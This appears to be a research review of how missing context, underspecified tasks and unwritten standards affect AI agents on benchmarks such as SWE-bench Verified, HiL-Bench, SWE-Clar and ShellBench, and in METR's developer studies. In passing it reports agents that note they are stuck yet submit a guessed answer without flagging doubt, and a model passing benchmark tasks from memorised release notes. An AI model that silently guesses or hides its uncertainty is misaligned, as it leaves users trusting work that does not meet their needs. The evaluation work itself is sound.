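METR scrambled the file names in one task and kept the underlying question the same. Since 2025, other researchers have made similar changes to hundreds of tasks by withholding part of a complete problem statement. The resulting tasks are underspecified, meaning they leave open something the answer will be graded on. These experiments isolate missing information, which is one part of messiness.

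### One problem spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete problems from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay builds 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his speed, his target and the melting rate in separate messages. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will give three hours.

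Another AI model plays the user and has all the pieces. After each reply it reveals at most one, choosing whichever best fits the conversation, so a model that asks a sensible question tends to get the answer. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or the pieces run out. In the 2026 version of the paper, Laban and colleagues point out that this scoring favours the split condition, because the model can make several attempts and the best one counts.

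Rewording a problem might lose information or make it harder to understand, so Laban and colleagues also gave models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. Scores on the list averaged 95.1% of those on the original problems, so the rewording did little harm. When the pieces arrived one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. The strongest models lost about as much as the weakest. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

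The researchers ran each conversation ten times to find out whether models had become less able or less consistent. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on a problem, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the problems lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%.

Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when the statement is complete, but in only six when it is split. Its average falls from 100 to 60, but its aptitude, defined as its 90th-percentile score, stays at 100, so the whole loss counts as unreliability. This definition is generous, because two successes in ten are enough for full marks on a problem marked right or wrong. The small fall in aptitude means that models could usually still reach the answer in their best runs, but a user who has the conversation once can't count on getting one of those runs.

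Models often went wrong by proposing a full solution too early. They filled the gaps with assumptions, then relied on their earlier answers even after new facts contradicted them. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a problem into just two messages caused the effect. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' replies didn't fix it.

Missing context can't explain the whole drop in split conversations. In another test, the simulated user ended a split conversation by repeating every piece in a single message and letting the model try again. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original problem, 90.9 with the list, 59.1 with the split version and 76.6 after the final reminder. It had all the facts in one message by then, but still scored 14 points lower than it did with the same facts in a fresh conversation.

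### The same test on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the split test on five models, counting only the final answer. All five still did worse, with losses from 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, whereas its scores across the six kinds of task in the original experiment imply a loss of about 28. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on how researchers run the test, but Luna lost less than GPT-4o under the same conditions.

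Li and colleagues then tested whether a model's own earlier replies were lowering its score. They replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and asked for the final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering a small part of the loss. On tasks marked right or wrong, the change made 51% of the failed conversations succeed but made 15% of the successful ones fail. It helped most on tasks that involved issuing commands to other software and hurt on coding tasks, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is worth keeping. Some of the failed conversations would have succeeded on a rerun anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice.

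Laban's team has also tested newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Scores on complete problems rose quickly over the same period, so this modest progress fits the separate-difficulty view better than the same-trend view.

Yet the weakness seems fairly easy to train away. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to wait for all the information and then answer as it would have if everything had come at once. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on split problems rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model could already solve many of these problems but had not been trained to wait. Waiting may be harder with real users, because they might change their minds halfway through, which the simulated users never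 do.

### Making SWE-bench well posed

Software developers deal with incomplete requests every day, and the history of SWE-bench Verified shows how much work it takes to remove them. The original SWE-bench takes its tasks from issues, which are problems that people report on GitHub. An agent gets the text of an issue and the project's code and has to fix the problem. It succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests, which were written for the fix that the project adopted.

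OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that the code ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether he was missing anything. The project's developers later decided to withdraw the setting and agreed on the wording of a warning. The hidden test requires that exact warning, but the agent sees only the user's question, so it can't work out the wording however well it programs.

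OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers checking each one. They rated how unclear the issue was and how unfair the tests were, each from 0 to 3, and OpenAI discarded any task that a reviewer rated 2 or higher on either scale. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks as underspecified and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. Filtering for these and other faults removed 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31% must have had both an underspecified issue and unfair tests, as the scikit-learn task does. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder.

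GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. If the 500 tasks were typical of those that passed review, GPT-4o had solved only about 8% of the discarded ones. The missing-context view explains this well, since a skilled person who saw only the issue would also fail to guess the wording of a warning. The review also shifted the benchmark towards shorter tasks. About 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of the new ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so this shift can't explain the whole improvement.

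The review missed some problems. By February 2026, the best score had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked features that the issue never mentioned. In one case, the tests covered three issues that the adopted fix had resolved together, but the agent had been told about only one.

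Those faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the collection. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, barely above the record at the time. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks had problems. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Models could still pass some faulty tasks if they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting scores. Because a model can remember details that a task leaves out, a high score need not mean that an agent handles vague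 requests well.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, some because the prompt omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce. The explanation it offers is that issues and code changes were written for people who could discuss them at length. Cutting a task out of that discussion leaves the test with standards that the agent never hears about. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept a fix that passes the tests is yet another question.)

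### Letting the agent ask

If a request is incomplete, a good employee asks about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do the same by restoring the vagueness that OpenAI had removed in making SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened all 500 issues in the benchmark, dropping details such as error messages and code samples. Agents then worked with the full issue, with the short version alone, or with the short version and a simulated user that could answer questions from the full one. The simulated user also had the names of the files that needed changing.

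Agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions mentioned it, so the researchers tried three levels of encouragement on a random mix of full and shortened issues. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the shortened issues when told only that it could ask if something was unclear. When told that asking was critical to success, it missed 18% and asked needlessly on only 3% of the full ones. Other models were worse at telling the two kinds of issue apart. With encouragement, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed far fewer gaps but also asked questions on at least 24% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all, and Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every issue when encouraged.

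When the instructions required models to ask questions, every model solved more of the shortened issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on full issues, and Llama reached 54%. These figures overstate how much of the lost performance the answers restored. For example, an agent that solves 50% of full issues, 30% of shortened ones and 40% after asking has reached 80% of its full score but regained only half of what it lost.

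Missing information matters more in two benchmarks from 2026. For one of them, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that an agent can't fill by searching or guessing. One question about motor racing asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Many gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but 11% when it had to ask its questions without looking at it.

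*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, where each client had paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, with no set limit, and then builds the software without further help. Its instructions require it to ask about critical details. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed in each condition. On HiL-Bench, a task counts as passed if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

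| Benchmark and model | Gaps left open | Agent can ask | All information given | Share of the loss recovered by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 | 62% |
| SWE-Clar, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 | 52% |
| HiL-Bench databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 or less | 39 | 91 | 40–43% |
| HiL-Bench databases, GPT-5.4 | 5 or less | 17 | 86 | 15–20% |
| HiL-Bench programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 or less | 9 | 69 | 7–14% |

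We can learn little about AI from the near-zero scores in the first column, because both sets of tasks depend on facts that the agent has no way of knowing. Trinh and colleagues even discarded tasks that models could pass without asking. In the last column, which is more informative, agents recovered over half of the loss on SWE-Clar and much less on HiL-Bench. Several differences in design may explain this. SWE-Clar's agents are newer, are told to ask, and ask all their questions before they start. Its client also answers broad questions, while the simulated expert in HiL-Bench replies "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks about a specific gap. A real client probably falls between the two, and in many firms several colleagues would each know part of the answer.

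On the HiL-Bench database tasks, unasked questions seem to explain most of the failures. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps. At that rate, it would find every gap in a four-gap task 14% of the time if given one attempt, and 36% of the time if given three. Its actual pass rate was 39%. This calculation treats gaps and attempts as independent, which they surely aren't, but it suggests that the agent usually succeeded once it had asked about everything that mattered.

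Newer models score higher on HiL-Bench. On a later leaderboard from Scale Labs, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra has 65.32. These scores may combine the number and relevance of an agent's questions instead of counting the tasks it passed, so they can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

Luna failed a quarter of the SWE-Clar jobs even when it had every requirement. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the main comparison, passed 67% after asking its own questions. Supplying context would help these agents a great deal, but they would still fail too often to be reliable contractors.

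### Fuller briefs for professional work

Most of these experiments concern code, where a program can check the result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Other experts judge the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. In this kind of holistic review, graders decide whether the work could be used as it stands, so the tasks don't need an answer that a program can mark.

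By late 2025, the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' own work on GDPval. Professionals judge the work, but each task comes with a full brief and supporting material. The strong results therefore count against the idea that AI can do well only where a program does the grading. They are compatible with the view that AI struggles when context is missing, because the person who wrote the brief had already gathered the facts.

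Patwardhan and colleagues also varied how much context the models received and found that more context improved the work. This by itself doesn't show which of the three views is right, since a human expert given little context would presumably do worse too.

### Three ways to fail

An agent that fails on an incomplete request may have gone wrong in any of three places, and each bears differently on the missing-context view. For example, a manager might want a sales forecast, and the manager's directors expect to see invoiced revenue.

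**Not noticing the gap.** The agent finds a table of orders, assumes that orders are sales, and builds a forecast from the wrong figures. Trinh and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. On the database tasks, mistaken beliefs made up at least three quarters of these models' reasoning errors, and having someone to ask barely changed how they failed. A colleague's offer of help is of little use to an agent like this, because it doesn't know that it needs any. Telling the agent about invoices at the start would fix the forecast, as the missing-context view predicts. But the manager would need to know in advance which facts the agent lacked, and she may never have thought about the difference between orders and invoices.

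**Guessing instead of asking.** The agent writes in its notes that "sales" could mean orders or invoices, picks orders, and sends the forecast without mentioning the doubt. Similarly, in 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures to follow what the task required, it noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The agent in the forecast example could have got the context it needed by asking one question, so "missing context" only partly describes the problem. The habit may come from how companies train and test models. As Trinh and colleagues point out, a benchmark with complete instructions gives a lucky guess the same score as a careful question, and there is usually nobody to ask.

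Training can change these habits quickly. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a small reward for each useful question and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant one. The model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than which details are usually missing from database tasks. If such training becomes common, this part of the handicap could shrink within a few generations of models.

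**Failing to use the answer.** The agent asks, learns that the directors want a forecast based on invoices, and still sends one based on the orders in its first draft. GPT-4o's result after the final reminder is the clearest evidence of this failure. In the Ambig-SWE experiment, after the simulated user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it often searched the code for them again. This failure is direct evidence against the missing-context view, because the agent has the context and still gets the work wrong.

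Misunderstanding requirements that the client has explained appears to be less common in newer models, at least when they ask their questions before starting work. Li, Wang and colleagues quizzed each agent on what the client wanted, and the nine models got only 2.8% to 6.4% of the fully explained requirements wrong. But if a job had five requirements and a model had a 5% chance of misunderstanding each, about 23% of jobs would contain at least one mistake. Models also built some features correctly after describing them wrongly in the quiz, and got others wrong after describing them correctly.

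People do all three as well. A new analyst may not know that orders and invoices differ, may be too embarrassed to ask, or may stick with a first draft because it took all morning. The experiments compare models with each other and with themselves under better conditions, so they can't show how much of the loss is specific to AI. An easy first test would be to give people the snowball problem and similar ones, one fact at a time.

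## Context that insiders have and newcomers must gather

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues ran a very small comparison between AI agents and people who lacked the same context. They used five issues from the code METR uses to analyse its own data. They timed the staff who maintain the code and skilled contractors who had never seen it as they worked on these issues, and gave the same issues to AI agents.

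Context here means information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts don't have. A maintainer fixing a bug may remember similar bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether colleagues would want a quick patch or a thorough repair.

### Five issues from METR's own code

These were real jobs that nobody had selected for being easy to grade. Maintainers marked each fix by hand, as if reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to a project). A fix scored 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. One issue described two unrelated jobs, so Kwa and colleagues split it. Each model made at least five attempts at each job, and the table gives its average score.

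| Job | Maintainer | Outsider | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash caused by a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Correct the weights in a statistical resampling method | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First half of the double issue | 235 min | no time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half of the double issue | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Another issue | 20 min | no time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
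| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the four jobs timed for both groups. The figure of 5 is probably too low, because the outsider's fix for that job took 113 minutes, scored only 0.25 and still needed work. The issue description is just a title and one sentence, which says that the method doesn't reweight runs. A maintainer knows which runs to reweight, what weights they should have and where in the code to put them.

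The agents' scores fit the outsiders' times much better than the maintainers'. For a rough check, we again assume that a model's odds of success equal its time horizon divided by the time a person takes. The next table averages over the four jobs that have both an outsider's and a maintainer's time, and treats average scores as success rates.

| Model | Time horizon | Expected from maintainers' times | Expected from outsiders' times | Actual |
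|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 min | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 min | 83% | 31% | 43% |

This supports the missing-context view, since on average the agents did about as well as we would expect of newcomers. But the match doesn't hold for individual jobs. o1 nearly always solved two of the four jobs and never solved the other two. The outsider took 81 minutes on one job where o1 did well and 93 on one where it always failed, and a 12-minute difference can't explain such a drop. With four jobs, each timed on a single outsider, and models released in 2024, the agreement could easily be luck.

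### A five-minute job that no model finished

The commenting job is the worst fit, since it took a maintainer less than five minutes but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. Only GPT-4o scored any points, and its average implies that one of its 12 attempts scored 0.25. Like the models, the outsider started without context, but after an hour and a half had written comments the maintainers could accept.

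The agents could open all ten files, just as the outsider could. But they didn't understand how the files fitted together, which the outsider learned by reading them. So the agents started this job missing context, but that doesn't explain why they were still stuck at the end.

Models already had information about the tools that outsiders had to look up, but they lost track of the larger codebase. An outsider and a model might therefore work well together, since each has information the other lacks. A maintainer already knows both the tools and the code, and so has less to gain from the help of either.

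### The choice of human yardstick

If an agent succeeds half the time on jobs like the missing folder, its time horizon is 81 minutes when measured by the outsider's time and 5 minutes when measured by the maintainer's. The difference is four doublings, or 28 months at seven months per doubling. By comparison, Thomas Kwa writes in a note for METR that measuring human times differently, such as by using another kind of average, could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. METR's main tasks need little context, so the gap between insiders and outsiders should be much smaller there.

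In these four jobs, the outsider's extra time seems closer to a fixed amount than to a multiple of the maintainer's time. It ranges only from 64 to 93 minutes, while the ratio of outsider to maintainer time varies more than threefold. If a newcomer always needed about 80 minutes to get oriented, a job in the same code that takes a maintainer ten hours would take the newcomer 11 hours and 20 minutes, only 13% longer.

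A second small check by Kwa and colleagues suggests the same pattern. They timed contractors on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose reviewers had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Four fixes in the "under 15 minutes" group took the contractors 33 minutes on average, about eight times a typical estimate for that group. Two fixes in the "one to four hours" group took between two and three hours, about as estimated. Witkin suspected the opposite, that insiders' advantage would be largest on long tasks. If he is wrong about this, progress measured against insiders would be faster than METR's chart suggests.

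The effort of gathering context may grow with the length of the task, however. A fix that takes an afternoon seldom depends on a decision from three years ago or on another team's plans, but a six-month project probably does. In an online comment on METR's paper, Samuel Albanie treats the gap between maintainers and outsiders as a roughly tenfold benefit of onboarding, the period when a new employee learns the job. He argues that agents can read far faster than people, but firms don't yet give them the emails, chat threads, plans and old discussions that employees absorb. He calls this unused information a "context overhang" and predicts that time horizons will rise sharply when agents get it, and more smoothly afterwards. Because longer tasks tend to need more context, he thinks METR's trend will prove to be an underestimate.

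Albanie is surely right that agents often see much less than employees do. But his claim that agents will get most of the benefit of onboarding once they have the same records is doubtful. He sees no compelling reason why they shouldn't, but in one case, the commenting job, models had the relevant files and couldn't use them. Those were 2024 models, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

### When delegating saves time

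An insider's speed also affects whether an agent is worth using. Suppose a person needs t minutes to do a job herself and g minutes to check an agent's fix. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails she does the job herself. Delegating then takes, on average,

g + (1 − p) × t

minutes, which is less than t only if p is greater than g/t.

Kwa and colleagues report that maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade a fix, so on a five-minute job an agent must succeed in more than 70% of attempts to save a maintainer time. Contractors took 8 minutes to grade a fix, so on an 81-minute job the agent needs to succeed in only about 10% of attempts. An agent with a 40% success rate would cut the contractor's average from 81 minutes to 57 but raise the maintainer's from 5 to 6.5.

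Real cases would be less clear-cut, because easy fixes are quicker than average to check and the formula omits the time spent writing instructions. The outsider is also a worse judge of the result. Maintainers' grades correlated with each other's at about 0.9, and contractors' at only 0.5 to 0.6. Some of the outsider's apparent savings would come from accepting fixes that a maintainer would send back.

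### Experienced developers on their own projects

In its trial of AI tools, METR put experienced open-source developers in the maintainer's position by asking them to list tasks from their own projects. It then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR's original analysis listed the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects and long familiarity with the code among the likely causes of the slowdown. The formula above shows how these could contribute, because someone who can fix a problem quickly has little time to save. But the trial varied access to AI, not access to unwritten knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the slowdown came from missing context and how much from unreliable tools.

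In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. They contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

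If unwritten knowledge were the main obstacle, we might expect AI to help most on young projects, which have accumulated less of it. The new recruits came from more varied projects, including smaller and less mature ones, yet their estimated gain was smaller. This is only slight evidence against the view that missing context is the main obstacle, because the intervals around the two estimates overlap almost completely.

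METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

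Even one such omission can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer doesn't submit the last task, the measured saving is zero.

The times were also less reliable because some people worked on something else while an agent ran. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one of them finished none of those tasks.

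METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw figures show. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a 20% speedup, using values deliberately chosen to favour AI.

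The returning developers presumably knew their projects at least as well in the second trial as in the first. If AI slowed them down in early 2025 and sped them up later, the tools improved enough to outweigh the insiders' advantage. Better models may have gathered more context on their own, or developers may have learned to supply it. Either would suggest that AI's disadvantage from lacking insiders' knowledge can shrink.

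### An assistant with all the files

Albanie's forecast is about what happens when agents can read the records that insiders use. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, late 2026) comes close to testing this for everyday tasks. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. A typical request has 43 words, and a typical workspace has 188 files, such as emails, receipts, calendar exports, chat logs and saved web pages. Some of the records are out of date or contradict each other. The agent is roughly like a new personal assistant who has access to everything but remembers none of it.

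*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced the first edition in November, covering 12 models. A December revision covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts. The best average in both is 62.5%, for GPT-6 Astra. On most tasks, an attempt must meet every requirement on a list, typically seven or eight, so an agent with this score may still do most of the work correctly. An agent that met each of eight requirements 94% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 61% of tasks.

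In one task, Zainab asks the agent for a short note that recommends a restaurant for that evening and rules out the options that almost fit. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but according to an email from that afternoon, it is closed for a private party. A table at a Thai restaurant is at a different branch. Two of the four diners have allergies, and Zainab has to be back online by 8:45. A friend who had followed the group chat would already know much of this, but the agent has to piece it together from 180 files.

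Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but only 220 attempts passed. Zainab had asked for the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing, and an attempt had to name five particular records to pass. 518 attempts failed only because they did not meet this requirement. One attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, for example, left out two of the records. Without the requirement, 87% of attempts would have passed. Koc and colleagues check for named sources in 77 of their tasks, so the overall scores probably understate how often agents get the facts right.

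On other tasks, agents more often mishandled what was in the records. The table shows some of the safety requirements that agents failed most often on the tasks chosen for public release.

| What the answer had to do | Attempts that failed |
|---|---|
| Allow for a child's school pickup, with a backup arranged in time | 76% |
| Avoid a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or charges from the wrong month | 40% |
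| Reject a saved train page from an earlier trip, and not miss a pickup to keep a non-refundable seat | 39% |
| Avoid draft or copied figures in a settlement, and not publish transaction identifiers | 24% |
| Treat an old train journey as superseded, and not plan from out-of-date records | 10% |

The school pickup is a good example of insider knowledge, since a parent would remember it without a calendar. Agents may have overlooked it less often than their three-in-four failure rate suggests, because an answer could fail just by not mentioning the pickup, even if the plan left time for it. Several requirements also combine two or three conditions, so a failure on the train page might have been about the seat.

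In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, a press article on the launch, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that 51% of failures involved leaving out information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. If both figures are right, agents had already collected the missing information in about 44% of all failures. The December paper doesn't contain either figure, and Koc and colleagues warn that their counts for the dinner task can't show which records an agent read. The 44% is therefore plausible but weakly supported.

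Repeated attempts give better evidence that access wasn't the only problem. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times. These figures imply that about a third of its failures were on tasks it completed in another attempt, with the same files. Some of this inconsistency comes from the AI model that grades the answers. Human annotators who rechecked a sample of its verdicts on single requirements disagreed with 16 of 80 fails and 12 of 198 passes.

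Using more compute on the same files also helped. Eighteen of the 19 models scored higher at their highest effort setting than at their lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, the best average at any setting. In Albanie's terms, giving agents the records removes only part of the overhang, because agents must also put enough work into reading and connecting them.

Giving an agent records is different from telling it the relevant facts. When the SWE-Clar researchers gave agents all the requirements for a freelance job, someone had already decided which facts mattered. ShellBench leaves that decision to the agent, as an employer usually does when giving a new assistant access to a shared drive. Naming the five decisive files in the dinner task's request would help show how many of the remaining failures come from trouble deciding what is relevant.

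Human scores on the same tasks would also help, but Koc and colleagues report none, though they had people review every task for fairness. A stranger given Zainab's laptop might also pick the right restaurant and forget to cite the voucher list, in which case the low pass rate would be little evidence of a weakness specific to AI.

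## Unwritten standards of acceptable work

Zainab at least told the agent that she wanted to see the files behind its decision. People who judge work also apply standards they have never written down. Software is a good place to study these standards because automated tests and a person can both check the same code. The tests check whether the code works. A maintainer also considers whether other people can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions, and how hard it will be to change in three years.

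### Eighteen issues from two projects

METR first measured the difference between these judgements in August 2025. Its *Research Update* describes how an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from stdlib-js and hypothesis, two large open-source projects whose developers had taken part in METR's productivity trial. Maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. METR chose issues whose original fix came with tests and hid those tests from the agent.

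The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (confidence interval 19% to 57%). METR's main measurements give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, which implies a success rate of about 43% on tasks that take people 1.3 hours. So under automatic grading, real issues were about as hard for the model as METR's own tasks.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand, one per issue, and found that none could go into the project without substantial further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the fair comparison is four passes against no acceptable changes, a smaller gap than 38% against zero. Even if a project would accept half of the changes that pass its tests, a sample of four would contain no acceptable one about 6% of the time.

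| Problem found in review | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The function itself is wrong or incomplete | 100% | 25% |
| The change has too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults that a checking program reports | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses, such as long-winded or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

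Every change had at least three of these problems. Apart from errors in the function itself, the problems were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. METR had also told the agent in writing to run any formatting checks the project provides, yet about three quarters of its changes had faults of the kind such checks catch.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the four changes that had passed, about a third of the time maintainers had needed for a whole issue. The estimate is rough and may be too low, because METR's staff made it by comparing each change with the finished human version, which a maintainer reviewing new work would not have.

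### A correct function that fails review

One of the stdlib-js issues asks for a function that extracts part of a text and treats each emoji as one character. Programming languages already have functions for extracting text, but these can split an emoji. An emoji of a family of four looks like one character, but the computer stores it as several joined together, so an ordinary function may cut between the parents and the children. The issue gives the function's name and inputs and links to related code in the library, and METR calls the instructions specific and unambiguous.

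The developer who originally resolved the issue had written 26 tests, covering emoji with different skin tones, Hindi and Chinese text, and positions counted backwards from the end. The agent's function passed them, and METR judged that it did the same thing as the human version. But METR found the other four problems in the table. The agent's work lacked proper tests and documentation. The agent had also written its own code for counting characters, although the library already has a function for that, and added input checks that METR considered redundant.

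Someone who only uses the function would never notice the duplication, but the maintainers would now have two pieces of code for counting characters. If a new kind of emoji broke both, a maintainer who fixed the library's version might not know that the other existed. METR estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes.

The missing-context view explains this failure poorly. METR reviewed all 18 issues and believes none required private knowledge, because both projects hold their discussions in public and document their conventions well. The agent could have found the existing function by searching the library and copied the layout of neighbouring tests and documentation. It either didn't look for the projects' standards or didn't apply them.

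In another stdlib-js issue, the function had to apply an operation to each item in a list. The agent's version then returned the list, while the human version returned nothing. Neither the issue nor the tests specify which is right, so METR counted the agent's function as correct. An insider might have a preference, but the agent could not have learned it by reading.

### Maintainers who didn't know the author

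In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four actual maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two of them work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The changes were for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI had filtered to remove vague issues and unfair tests. Five models wrote the changes, the oldest an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

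The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, and accepted each one or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests. This favoured the AI, since missing tests were the most common fault in the August study.

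Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. This seems safe, because when maintainers reviewed 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, they found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

Maintainers can be stricter or more lenient from one day to the next, so METR measured how often they would accept work that was good enough. It gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%, meaning that they accept its changes half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

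METR reports that test scores exceed maintainers' acceptance rates by 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and by 24.2 after it. The averages below follow from these two figures.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes, average of five models | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Human changes | 100% | 68% | 100% |

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. The adjustment rests on only 47 human changes, and METR's margins of error don't include the resulting uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 30 at 81%, so there is a gap in either case. Some maintainers may also have accepted the human changes because they recognised them as part of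 their own project. If so, 68% is too high, and METR's adjustment underestimates how many AI changes maintainers would accept.

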